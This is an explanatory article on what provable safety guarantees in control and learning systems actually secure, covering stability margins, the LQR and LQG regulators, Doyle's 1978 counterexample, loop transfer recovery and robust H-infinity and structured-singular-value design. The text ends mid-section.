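# What provable safety guarantees for learning systems secure in practice

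## What a safety guarantee states and where it can fail

A provable safety guarantee is a theorem about how a machine behaves. It states that if certain assumptions hold, a property holds, usually that some bad outcome never happens or happens with at most a stated probability. People most want such theorems for learning systems, whose behaviour comes at least partly from data, because nobody can determine that behaviour from the design alone. This also makes the theorems hard to prove. For example, a designer may have to prove a property of a robot arm that lifts loads of unknown mass or works beside people whose plans are unknown.

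Control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots, thermostats and cruise control, has worked with guarantees of this kind for decades and supplies most of the vocabulary. Control engineers call the decision rule in such a machine a "controller", and machine-learning researchers call it a "policy". *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review that covers both fields, uses the two words interchangeably for a rule that turns observations into actions.

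### A shower as a feedback loop

The introduction to Laurent Lessard's course notes on control describes a person trying to get a shower to the right temperature. The valve, pipes and water are the *plant*, the physical system to be controlled. The bather has a *model* of it, perhaps only a belief that one notch of the knob adds one degree, and a *policy*, such as turning the knob one notch hotter for every degree the water feels too cold. The bather's hand provides the *measurement*, which can be wrong. A toilet flushed elsewhere in the building is a *disturbance*, because it changes the temperature without the knob moving. The bather could also skip the measurement, turn the knob to yesterday's setting and wait. This is called *open-loop control*, and it works only to the extent that the model matches the shower. Feeling the water and adjusting the knob in response is *closed-loop control*,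 which works even in an unfamiliar shower.

Feedback corrections can themselves do harm. Suppose the bather turns the knob, waits for the water to respond fully, and only then corrects again. If one notch really adds *g* degrees and the bather turns *k* notches per degree of error, each round multiplies the error by 1 − *kg*. If the model is right and both numbers are 1, the error vanishes in one round. If a notch really adds 1.5 degrees, water that was 10 degrees too cold becomes 5 too hot, then 2.5 too cold, and eventually settles. At 2.5 degrees a notch, the same policy turns water that was 10 degrees too cold into water 15 too hot, then 22.5 too cold. In the working definition from Åström and Murray's *Feedback Systems* (2008), a loop is *stable* when bounded disturbances give bounded errors. For this shower, that requires *kg* to be between 0 and 2.

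### Gain margin and phase margin

A *margin* is how far a quantity can differ from its value in the model before the guaranteed property fails. The *gain margin* is the factor by which amplification around the loop can grow before the loop becomes unstable. The bather whose model has one degree per notch has a gain margin of 2.

The *phase margin* is the extra lag, measured as an angle, that brings a loop to the edge of instability. Suppose the pipe is longer, so that the water on the hand always reflects the knob setting of one round earlier. With *k* and *g* both equal to 1, the error now runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and repeats indefinitely. The added lag of one round is a sixth of this six-round cycle, so the original loop's phase margin is 60 degrees. A more cautious bather, who turns the knob half a notch per degree of error, has a gain margin of 4, and the loop stays stable even with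 the longer pipe. But this bather corrects more slowly, because with the original pipe each correction halves the error instead of removing it.

Åström and Murray give 2 to 5 as a reasonable gain margin and 30 to 60 degrees as a reasonable phase margin, so the first bather's loop was acceptable by their standard. The textbook *Process Control* recommends stricter minimums of 2.5 and 60 degrees. These are rules of thumb about how wrong models tend to be. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes a United States military specification that requires margins in flight control systems to allow for errors in the mathematical model, changes in the environment, wear, and mistakes by maintenance crews.

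A control loop can have good stability margins and still be close to instability. Åström and Murray construct a loop with a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70 degrees that oscillates badly, because modest simultaneous errors in gain and phase would bring it to the edge of instability. A similar problem arises with aircraft, where the specification had engineers vary one feedback path at a time and hold the others at their nominal values. Lehtomaki and colleagues pointed out that a change of speed or altitude alters the effectiveness of every control surface at once.

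### Assumptions, property and quantifier

A guarantee has three parts, and omitting any of them changes what a reader should conclude. The assumptions describe the plant, the disturbances and whatever else the proof takes as given. The property is what follows from them. The quantifier specifies whether the property holds always, with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ, or only in the limit as time or data grows without bound.

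In their review, Brunke and colleagues define safety for robots using two functions. The function *f* gives the robot's next state from its present state, its action and random noise, and the constraint function *c* is at or below zero whenever the robot is within its safety limits. A hard guarantee requires *c* ≤ 0 at every moment, while a probabilistic one requires *c* ≤ 0 with at least a chosen probability. A soft version only penalises violations during optimisation, so it hardly counts as a guarantee. Brunke and colleagues state that safety guarantees of any strength can come only from the assumptions and structure that the designer wrote into the problem.

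Some assumptions can become theorems with more work. *Igloo* (2020), a framework for verifying distributed software, lists the operating system among its assumptions and notes that a link to a verified operating system would remove this one. Its description of what an attacker can do remains an assumption, because no formal proof can establish what real attackers can do.

The meaning of a probabilistic guarantee depends on what the probability refers to. Brunke and colleagues apply it to each time step. If violations are independent, a robot that stays within its limits with probability 0.999 per step has about a 63% chance of breaking them at least once in 1,000 steps. In learning theory, δ is more often the probability of drawing an unrepresentative training sample, in which case the theorem gives no protection.

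Proofs also differ in the kind of property they establish, and authors sometimes switch between kinds with little warning. A *convergence proof* shows that a learning process approaches some value or policy as data accumulates. Alone, it doesn't establish how the system behaves in the meantime, which may be the entire time it is in use. A *stability proof* shows that errors stay bounded, or that the system returns to its target after a disturbance. A *safety proof* shows that the system never enters a forbidden region.

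*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea of safety as "bad things do not happen" to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. Its counterpart is liveness, which means that good things eventually happen, such as a system returning to a target. The paper defines a system as safe if it never leaves a safe set once it starts inside it, and argues that control theory had given safety far less attention than stability.

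The shower example shows that a stable system can still be unsafe. Suppose the target is 38 °C, the water starts at 28 °C, and each notch of the knob adds 1.9 degrees when the bather expects one. Each correction multiplies the error by −0.9, so the loop is stable and the water eventually settles at 38 °C, but the first correction takes it to 47 °C. A shower that varied between 36 °C and 40 °C forever would not burn anyone, even though it would never settle.

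### Four ways a correct proof can fail to secure safety

Even a correct proof of a genuine safety property can fail the people who rely on it.

*Model mismatch* is any difference between the model in the proof and the actual system. The knob that adds 2.5 degrees a notch and the longer pipe are both examples. Every model is wrong somewhere, and Lehtomaki and colleagues complain that modelers rarely state the range of inputs for which their models hold: "there is no 'truth in modeling' law in systems theory". A close match in ordinary tests doesn't show that a model is adequate. Ben Recht's *Small World Models* (2026) describes Karl Åström's example of two systems that look alike when driven open loop but behave very differently under feedback, because a filter in one of them slightly weakens the frequencies needed to stabilise it. Recht doubts that this is a widespread problem for small robots,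 but makes an exception for complex aerospace systems. John Doyle's 1978 counterexample showed that even a provably optimal controller can have a vanishingly small margin against such errors.

A *specification gap* is a difference between the property proved and the safety that people want. Some image classifiers come with a proof that no sufficiently small change to a picture will alter the label they give it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made changes within the proved limit that altered what the picture showed, according to human labellers. The classifiers kept the old label, as proved, but that label was now wrong. Ordinary software has the same problem. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports non-trivial errors in the specifications of code that engineers had already verified, and one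 bug report to Amazon Web Services led to a large audit that found many related issues.

The *implementation gap* is the difference between the algorithm or network in the proof and the one that runs. Proofs about neural networks normally treat the weights and sums as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In double-precision arithmetic, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1, so the order in which a chip adds terms can change the output. This undermines even a *sound verifier*, a program that never declares a property true when it is false. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable because each one checked the exact network rather than the deployed one. The attack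 requires a malicious builder who knows the machine the network will run on, so the result does not estimate how often honestly trained networks go wrong.

The best-documented evidence on this gap comes from CompCert and is rather encouraging. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and its central translation steps are formally verified. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), none of the problems found in CompCert were in the verified parts. Most were in the unverified last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. The total number of problems was many orders of magnitude lower than in ordinary compilers.

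A *vacuous bound* is true but too loose to rule out anything of interest. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of a theorem that caps a classifier's error rate at more than 100%. For years, bounds in deep learning were usually vacuous, because theorems about performance on new data weaken as the number of adjustable parameters grows. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy obtained nonvacuous bounds for networks with millions of parameters trained on only tens of thousands of examples, but the networks had to have randomised weights.

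Later work produced non-vacuous bounds for language models, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that one of them covers a version of LLaMA 2 compressed to two bits per weight, not the original that people use. The compression that makes the bound non-vacuous also creates an implementation gap.

### What a clean record supports

*Verified safety* is safety argued from a proof about a model. The alternative is *empirical safety*, which is argued from running the system, in tests or in use, and counting failures. The arithmetic for empirical safety is simple when no failures are observed.

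If a system fails independently with probability *p* on each trial, the probability that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. So 3,000 clean trials support a claim of at most about 1 failure in 1,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read of a complication rate of zero, and said it holds for *n* above 30. In an example from *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a hospital moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors and sees no harm in six months, which is compatible with a risk of 3%.

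The bound applies to the underlying failure rate. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, note that people have wrongly taken it to mean that three is a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. If the true rate equals the bound, the next *n* trials will produce more than three failures about a third of the time.

The rule's assumption about the future matters more for a learning system. Future trials must resemble past ones, both in their conditions and in the system under test. Three thousand runs without a failure in summer give no such bound for winter. A policy that keeps learning, or that its makers retrain after every fault, is strictly a new system with a short record. The rule also assumes that observers recognised every failure.

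Even where all of this holds, testing for very rare disasters would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a test of one copy would take about 1.1 million years on average to produce a failure, and a test of 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. The same arithmetic limits what test mileage can show about deaths in automated cars.

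A safety proof can cover cases that would take more than a lifetime to test, but it holds only within its model of the system. Testing exercises the real system, including the parts the model leaves out, but only under the conditions that arise during the test. Assessing a system that comes with a proof therefore requires knowing exactly what the proof establishes, what it assumes, what happened when the system went into use, and how much of the system's safety the proof accounts for.

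## Optimal control and the missing margins of the LQG regulator

Around 1960 control theorists began to design controllers by optimisation. The designer supplies a model of the plant and an objective to minimise, and a computer works out the best policy for that model. *Optimal Linear Control* (Harvey, Safonov and colleagues, 1979), a report to the United States Office of Naval Research, listed the benefits promised by this approach, including optimal performance, guaranteed stability and design by computer. On an aircraft, guaranteed stability should have reduced flight testing. The report concluded that, with few exceptions, the benefits had not materialised.

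### The linear quadratic regulator

The basic problem of this kind is the *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR. The plant's *state*, the list of numbers that determines its future behaviour for given inputs, follows the linear equation dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x is the state, u is the control input, and A and B are constant matrices. For a pendulum, x would hold the angle and the speed of rotation. The designer chooses weights Q and R, and the controller must minimise the integral over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. A larger Q penalises deviations more heavily, and a larger R does the same for control effort.

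The best policy is a fixed matrix multiplied by the state, u = −Kx. The designer solves the Riccati equation, AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0, for the matrix P and then computes K = R⁻¹BᵀP. This assumes that sensors measure every component of the state.

A plant with one state shows where the margins come from. Let dx/dt = ax + u with a > 0, so that deviations grow without control, and let the cost be the integral of qx² + u². The Riccati equation becomes P² = 2aP + q, and the gain is k = P = a + √(a² + q). If the actuator delivers *m* times the commanded input, the state obeys dx/dt = (a − mk)x, which is stable when m > a/k. Since k is always more than 2a, the loop remains stable for any *m* from 1/2 upwards, even though the cost does not account for actuator error.

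The general proof uses the loop's response to a sine wave. If we break the loop at the plant's input and inject a wave of frequency ω, the complex number L(jω) gives the amplification and delay of the wave after one pass around the loop. Under the sign convention used here, a wave with L(jω) = −1 returns unchanged and sustains itself. As ω varies, L(jω) traces a curve called the Nyquist plot, and a modelling error destabilises a stable loop when it pushes this curve across −1.

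Rudolf Kalman showed in 1964 that every single-input LQR design keeps its curve well away from that point. Rearranging the Riccati equation gives

|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + h(ω)/R,

where h(ω) is the size, weighted by Q, of the state's response to a unit sine wave at the input. Because h cannot be negative, the curve never enters the disc of radius 1 around −1. Both margins follow by geometry. Multiplying the loop gain by *m* moves the point −1/m onto −1, and for every *m* above 1/2 the point −1/m lies inside the forbidden disc. Extra lag rotates the curve about the origin, so only points at distance 1 from the origin can land on −1. The nearest such point outside the disc forms an equilateral triangle with the origin and −1, and it must therefore turn through at least 60 degrees.

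P. K. Wong, a student of Michael Athans at MIT, extended the gain result in 1975 to plants with several inputs whose gains all change at once. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, added the phase result and covered some nonlinear, time-varying errors. An LQR design thus tolerates a gain factor from 1/2 to infinity, or up to 60 degrees of lag, in every input channel simultaneously. The aircraft specification of the time required less, since margins were tested one path at a time.

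### What the LQR margins leave out

The theorem requires the weight R to be diagonal when there are several inputs. Lehtomaki and colleagues constructed a two-input regulator with a non-diagonal R that an arbitrarily small error can destabilise, even though the regulator measures the whole state. The proof also assumes that the controller acts continuously. Postlethwaite (2000), in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, told an engineer that sampled designs only approach these margins as the sampling rate rises.

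A more basic difficulty is that no physical loop has the property the proof establishes. If a loop's curve stays outside the disc at every frequency, its gain falls off as 1/ω at high frequencies. Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that the gain of a real plant falls off at least as fast as 1/ω², because actuators, sensors and structures respond sluggishly to fast signals. The real curve must therefore enter the disc at some frequency. Designers can add a filter to the model to make the gain fall faster, but Harvey and colleagues found that the guaranteed margins then hold at the filter's input, and the margins at the plant shrink.

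High gains make this worse. In the one-state plant with a = 1 per second, q = 1 gives a phase margin of 66 degrees, which lets the loop tolerate an extra delay of 0.52 seconds. Raising q to 1,000,000 increases the phase margin to almost 90 degrees but cuts the tolerable delay to 1.6 milliseconds. A slow valve or a busy computer could then destabilise the loop despite its larger phase margin, so the margin means little without the frequency at which it applies.

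### The Kalman filter and the separation principle

Most plants have fewer sensors than states, and the sensors are noisy. The *linear quadratic Gaussian* problem, LQG, adds both difficulties. Random process noise w disturbs the state, so dx/dt = Ax + Bu + w, and the controller receives only the measurement y = Cx + v, where v is sensor noise. Both noises are Gaussian, and both are white, meaning that their past values don't help predict their future ones.

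The *Kalman filter* produces the best running estimate x̂ of the state under these assumptions. It runs a copy of the model alongside the plant, feeds the copy the same input, and corrects it by the difference between the actual and the predicted measurement:

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + H(y − Cx̂).

The gain H comes from a second Riccati equation. It is large when process noise dominates, because the model's predictions then quickly become inaccurate, and small when sensor noise dominates.

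Under the *separation principle*, the designer can solve the two problems independently. *About the loss of robustness of the LQG/LTR compensator* (Ursu and Toader, 2026) describes the designer computing K as if there were no noise and H as if there were no control problem, then applying u = −Kx̂. No other controller has a lower expected cost. The loop is also stable if the model is right. Both the plant and its copy receive Bu, so this term cancels from the equation for the estimation error x − x̂, and the error decays whatever the controller does.

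Engineers therefore had a regulator with large margins and a filter with similar ones, since the filter's Riccati equation is the dual of the regulator's. Lehtomaki and colleagues proved that the combination keeps these margins if the model inside the filter always matches the true plant. Someone would then have to correct the filter each time the plant changed, but margins are meant to cover errors that engineers don't know about.

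### Doyle's counterexample

John Doyle, then a consultant to Honeywell, settled the matter with a note of barely two pages. The abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads in full: "There are none." His plant has two states, one input and one sensor:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v.

The sensor noise has intensity 1 and the process noise has intensity σ. The cost per unit time is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so the designer chooses two numbers, q and σ.

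The regulator has the same gain *f* on both states. The Riccati equation then reduces to f² = 4f + q, whose positive root is f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter problem has the same form, with equal gains *d* satisfying d² = 4d + σ, so d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The controller is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂).

Suppose again that the actuator delivers *m* times the command, while the filter's copy of the model keeps m = 1. Plant and filter together have four states, and the loop is stable exactly when every root of the following polynomial in *s* has a negative real part:

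(s² + (f − 2)s + 1)(s² + (d − 2)s + 1) + (m − 1)df(2s − 1).

At m = 1 the last term vanishes. What remains is one factor for the regulator and one for the filter, which is the separation principle in algebraic form, and both factors are stable. For any other *m* the two designs interact. Stability requires every coefficient of the polynomial to be positive, and the constant term is 1 − (m − 1)df. Hence

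m < 1 + 1/(df).

The coefficient of *s* gives a lower limit, m > 1 − (f + d − 4)/(2df). These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and a full stability test moves the lower limit somewhat closer to 1. The table below gives the exact ranges. Its third column is for the same regulator with both states measured, which is stable for every *m* above 2/f.

| q and σ | f and d | Stable *m*, both states measured | Stable *m*, with the Kalman filter |
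|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 4 | 0.50 to ∞ | 0.924 to 1.0625 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.47 to ∞ | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 0.059 to ∞ | 0.973 to 1.0009 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,002 | 0.002 to ∞ | 0.999 to 1.000001 |

With q = σ = 1, an actuator 6% stronger than its specification destabilises the optimal controller. With both at 1,000, an excess of 0.1% is enough. As the weights grow, *d* and *f* grow without limit and the margin tends to zero, so no fixed margin can be proved for all LQG designs. Even with small weights, neither gain can fall below 4, so the upper limit never exceeds 1.0625, whereas Åström and Murray's rule of thumb is at least 2.

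Doyle also noted that the margins shrink when the designer penalizes control effort less or assumes more process noise. Engineers at the time often did both because they believed it made a design less sensitive to errors.

### Why the margins disappear

When the actuator delivers mu instead of u, the plant receives mBu but the filter still adds Bu to its prediction. The two terms no longer cancel, so (m − 1)Bu appears in the equation for the estimation error. The control now disturbs the estimate it depends on, creating a second feedback loop that neither the regulator nor the filter was designed to handle. In Doyle's plant, the strength of this loop is (m − 1)df, the actuator error multiplied by both optimal gains, so a more aggressive regulator or a more responsive filter makes the same small error more dangerous.

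The Nyquist plot gives the same result. At zero frequency Doyle's loop has L = −df/(df + 1), which is 1/(df + 1) from the critical point. That distance is 0.053 for q = σ = 1 and less than 0.001 for q = σ = 1,000. When both states are measured, the regulator's Nyquist plot never comes closer than 1 to the critical point.

The LQG problem does not penalise this. Its cost is an average over noise in a single plant, the one in the model, and the noise is independent of the control. An actuator error, by contrast, creates a disturbance proportional to the control. The cost does not reward controllers for working well on slightly different plants, so the optimum can lie right beside a region of instability. This is true however the optimum is found, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm that minimised the same cost in a simulator of the same plant would move towards the same controller.

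Some plants are difficult for any controller, so poor margins are not always the fault of LQG. The lecture notes MIT OpenCourseWare's *LQG Robustness* (2008) design an LQG controller for an inverted pendulum on a cart and find that it is stable at the nominal gain but unstable after a tiny change in either direction. The notes give it a "very limited chance" of working on real hardware and report that the result hardly depends on the weights, which suggests that LQG may not be to blame. The plant has an instability that grows at a rate of 5.6 per second, and the measurement introduces a zero at 5, so the sensor does not register motion that grows at 5 per second. Because the two rates are so close, a standard bound shows that the Nyquist plot must come within about 0.06 of −1 at some frequency, whatever linear controller is used. The remedy for this plant is another sensor. Doyle's plant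 has no such zero, and other controllers handle it with comfortable margins, so the fault in his example lies with the optimisation.

### The dispute of the 1970s

Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971) had already argued, in *Good, bad, or optimal?*, that optimal control of an industrial plant near a steady state is usually infeasible and can have serious defects when it is feasible. In the same journal issue, their article directly followed a long one by Athans on the uses of LQG. According to Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, Rosenbrock and McMorran considered it essential that a system keep an adequate margin when its loop gains change "in all combinations", a requirement that LQG theory didn't address. Even Athans, a leading advocate of LQG, remarked in 1971 that the most pressing need concerned inaccurate models.

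Chemical engineers had a similar complaint. In *Critique of Chemical Process Control Theory*, Foss (1973) argued that control theory was behind its application and had yet to meet the needs of those who would apply it. People who spoke of a gap between the two had usually implied that the theorists were ahead.

LQG controllers then gave disappointing results in trials on realistic problems. Safonov and Fan recount a classified study in which an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the simulated vessel surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft recommended "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify what pure theory had produced. Safonov and Fan blame inadequate attention to margins in both cases. They add that by 1975 most doctoral students in control no longer studied the classical methods, in which checking margins was routine.

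The submarine example is weaker evidence against LQG in particular than it looks. Lehtomaki and colleagues mention a study of the Trident's depth controller, probably the same one, in which the loop became unstable when one of two actuators saturated. A saturated actuator behaves like one with reduced gain, and the LQR guarantee covers reductions only up to one half. A regulator that measured the whole state could therefore have failed in the same way without contradicting the guarantee.

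Advocates of LQG had answered early criticism by citing the guaranteed margins of LQR as a sign of inherent robustness. Doyle's example removed that argument, because the controllers people built included filters. Doyle (1996) later wrote in *Robust and optimal control* that even the LQR guarantees "were of no practical value", and that the whole notion of guaranteed margins is "a bit silly". This is fair as a comment on the theorem, which guarantees tolerance of gain errors up to infinity in loops that no hardware can reproduce. It is too harsh if it means that LQR designs are fragile, since the distance from the critical point is real wherever the model holds.

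### Loop transfer recovery and the defence of LQG

Doyle ended his note with a possible repair, which was to design the filter for fictitious noise. He and Gunter Stein developed this into *loop transfer recovery*. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications for finite-dimensional SISO* (2025) credits Huibert Kwakernaak with an earlier, mirror-image method aimed at performance. In the version that Harvey and colleagues describe, the designer replaces the process noise intensity Q₀ with Q₀ + ρ²BVBᵀ, where V is a positive definite matrix and ρ is a scalar that the designer increases. The added noise enters through B, the same place actuator errors enter, so a filter designed for it relies less on the predicted effect of the control and more on the sensors. As ρ grows, the margins at the plant's input approach those of LQR.

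The method works on Doyle's plant if the designer replaces Doyle's noise model with fictitious noise that enters only the second equation, alongside the control. With q = 1 and a noise intensity of 1, the upper gain limit is only 1.08. At an intensity of one million, the loop is stable for *m* between 0.52 and 6.05, which would satisfy most engineers. At 10¹², the range is 0.47 to about 168, practically that of LQR. Raising σ in Doyle's original problem narrows the range instead, because there the noise enters both equations equally.

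The gain that corrects the estimate of x₂ is 4.6 in the first of these three designs, about 1,050 in the second and about a million in the third, and sensor noise passes through the same gain. Harvey and colleagues therefore describe the choice of ρ as a trade-off between stability margins and the accuracy of the estimate. The filter is no longer optimal for the actual noise, so the designer gives up some of the performance guaranteed by the LQG theorem in exchange for tolerance of errors that the theorem does not account for.

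Recovery also requires a *minimum-phase* plant, which rules out plants that first move the wrong way in response to a command. It restores the margins at the actuators or at the sensors, but not necessarily at both. In figures that Ursu and Toader reproduce for a vehicle's active suspension, the controller tolerated a 382% increase in the suspended mass when the whole state was measured, but only 3.31% with an ordinary Kalman filter. Recovery raised this to 523%. However, the first two designs tolerated any decrease in the mass, while even a small decrease would have destabilised the recovered one. Recovery protects against errors that act like a change of gain at the actuator, but a change in mass alters the plant in other ways too.

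The better defence of LQG was that designers could revise the computer's first answer. Lehtomaki and colleagues called the method a reasonable starting point that needs a fair amount of iteration, and cited a case in which an LQG loop had better margins than its full-state counterpart. They also showed a published design whose phase margin was under 10 degrees, and warned that such controllers can look reasonable in time-response plots. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes similarly advise designers to spend the time saved by automatic synthesis on checking robustness, though they add that a lack of it "is not always an issue". On this view, the LQG theorem is still useful because it quickly provides a candidate controller, even for plants with many inputs and outputs, but evidence that the candidate is safe must come from a separate analysis of its margins. Later methods, H-infinity design and the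 structured singular value, build such an analysis into the design.

### LQR margins in flight control in 2026

Aircraft engineers still use the LQR margins as a working guarantee. In *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems*, Lavretsky and Krstic (2026) design a controller to suppress wing rock, a rolling oscillation in delta-wing aircraft flying slowly with the nose high. Lavretsky works at Boeing, and the example aircraft is an F-16. The controller combines LQR feedback with a *disturbance observer*, a small filter that estimates how fast swirling air is changing the sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side.

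They claim the classical margins, a gain factor from 1/2 to infinity and 60 degrees of phase, at the aileron and rudder commands. The observer doesn't reduce these margins because, in their model, its output doesn't respond to motion that the control surfaces cause. This avoids the second feedback loop of Doyle's example only to the extent that the model is accurate. The guarantee saves work because an aircraft needs a set of gains for each of many combinations of speed and altitude, and the inequality covers all of them. With backstepping, a rival method, engineers would have to check the margins at each combination.

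There is no such guarantee at the sensors, and the margins there are smaller. For the loop through the sideslip measurement, Lavretsky and Krstic compute a phase margin of at least 50 degrees. The observer gives the yaw-rate loop an upper gain limit of 32 decibels, a factor of 40. In a related design that includes the actuator dynamics, the distance from the critical point with both inputs varying together is 0.93 instead of 1. By the formulas of Lehtomaki and colleagues, this still allows gain factors from about 0.52 to 14, or a phase shift of 55 degrees. The theorem's exact margins no longer hold, but the loss is small because these actuators respond much faster than the loop.

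The analysis also assumes that the aircraft measures its sideslip directly. Lavretsky and Krstic say they make this assumption for simplicity, and that tactical aircraft often estimate sideslip from lateral acceleration, rotation rates and the positions of the control surfaces. With such an estimator in the loop, the LQR inequality would no longer guarantee the margins at the actuators, and engineers would have to compute them for each flight condition.

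## Robust control and guarantees over a set of models

In the 1980s control theorists responded to Doyle's counterexample by trying to prove a different kind of theorem. The designer of a *robust* controller specifies a set of models that should contain the real plant, then proves that one fixed controller stabilises every model in the set. Optimality for any single model becomes secondary.

Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, divided the robustness problem into three questions: how close a given loop is to instability, whether the errors it tolerates include those that engineers should expect, and how to design a loop that tolerates them. He considered the first by far the easiest because it has an exact mathematical answer. Answering the second requires understanding the physics of the plant and the simplifications made in the model.

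### The small-gain theorem

A simple set of models has the form P = P₀(1 + WΔ), where P₀ is the nominal model and W gives the largest relative error at each frequency. Δ can be any stable system whose gain never exceeds 1, so the designer assumes nothing about the error except its size. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare recommend a W that rises with frequency when the model is less accurate for fast signals. A designer might allow for errors of 10% in the response to slow signals and 200% for fast signals, which can make a structure vibrate.

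The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in the 1960s, concerns a loop of two stable systems. If the product of their largest gains is below 1, every signal shrinks as it goes around, and the loop is stable. To use the theorem, the designer redraws the feedback loop so that Δ is one of the two systems and everything known is the other. If L is the nominal loop response, as in the previous section, a model in the set has the response L(1 + WΔ). The loop is on the edge of instability when this equals −1 at some frequency, and

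1 + L(1 + WΔ) = (1 + L)(1 + WTΔ), where T = L/(1 + L).

The first factor is never zero, because the controller stabilises the nominal model. The second is never zero if |WT| < 1 at every frequency, because |Δ| is at most 1. The loop is then stable for every model in the set. Checking sine waves is enough because the loop's growth rates change continuously as the error grows from zero, so no disturbance can start to grow without first passing through a sustained oscillation. MIT's *Robustness to Modeling Errors* calls this the zero exclusion principle.

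For this set the condition is also necessary. If |WT| reaches 1 at some frequency, the set contains a Δ whose phase makes the second factor zero. In Doyle's loop with q = σ = 1, |T| peaks at 17.9, so the loop tolerates relative errors up to 1/17.9, or 5.6%. This matches the upper gain limit of 1.056 in the earlier table.

### H-infinity design

The *H-infinity norm* of a stable system is its largest gain at any frequency, and H-infinity design minimises this peak. LQG design minimises an average over all frequencies, so it can leave a tall, narrow peak in T that adds little to the average but removes most of the margin.

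The designer also sets a performance target for the *sensitivity* S = 1/(1 + L), the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at each frequency. Feedback reduces disturbances where |S| is below 1 and amplifies them where it is above 1. The reciprocal of |S| is the distance from the Nyquist plot to the critical point, and *Robust Control* (Seiler, 2019) gives |S| ≤ 2 at all frequencies as a typical objective. S and T add up to 1, so they can't both be small at the same frequency. Designers usually want S to be small at low frequencies, where the model is good, and T to be small at high frequencies, where it is poor.

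An algorithm then searches for the controller by solving two Riccati equations to check whether any controller keeps the weighted peak of S and T below a trial value γ. It lowers γ until no controller can. If the final peak is below 1, the controller meets the performance target on the nominal model and stabilises every model in the set. Its average cost on the nominal model is generally higher than that of the LQG controller.

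### Errors that couple channels

Most plants have several inputs and outputs. In an espresso machine, for example, one controller can regulate the water temperature and another the pressure. An engineer could tune each loop separately and find a good margin in both, but the loops affect each other. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) shows how misleading separate margins can be, using a matrix T whose eigenvalues are both 1/2 and whose largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, is about 250. One such matrix has rows (1/2, 250) and (0, 1/2). Each channel affects itself with a factor of 1/2, and a signal in the second channel is multiplied by 250 when it reaches the first.

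The loop fails when an error matrix Δ makes the determinant of I + TΔ zero. If both channels have the same relative gain error δ, the determinant is (1 + δ/2)², which is zero only at δ = −2, so the loop tolerates errors up to size 2. If an error leaks a fraction ε of the first channel's signal into the second, the determinant is 1 + 250ε, which is zero at ε = −0.004. The leak creates a new loop in which one path multiplies the signal by 250 and the other returns 0.4% of it. Recht gives the same two margins, 2 when all channels have the same error and 0.004 when errors can couple them.

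For this matrix, independent gain errors δ₁ and δ₂ in the two channels give (1 + δ₁/2)(1 + δ₂/2), so the margin is still 2. An engineer could vary both gains at once and find nothing wrong, but the margin depends on which errors the engineer considered.

The *structured singular value*, written μ, makes this dependence explicit. The designer specifies which parts of Δ can be non-zero and which must be equal, and the smallest error of that form that destabilises the loop has size 1/μ. In the example, μ is 1/2 for independent gain errors and about 250 for arbitrary ones.

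Such a margin can be proved by changing the units of the second channel. Rescaling that channel by a factor θ turns the 250 into 250/θ and leaves the other entries unchanged. It doesn't affect independent gain errors, because an error of 10% is 10% in any units. For large θ the largest singular value falls almost to 1/2, and the small-gain theorem then guarantees a margin of almost 2. The same step would be invalid for a leak between channels, because the size of the leak depends on the units.

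### Conservatism and computing cost

A test that uses only the size of the error would give 0.004 in this example even if only the two gains could be wrong. It would be safe but too pessimistic by a factor of 500, so a designer who relied on it might reject a good controller. Lehtomaki's thesis showed that tests that also use the structure of the error can guarantee stability for larger errors.

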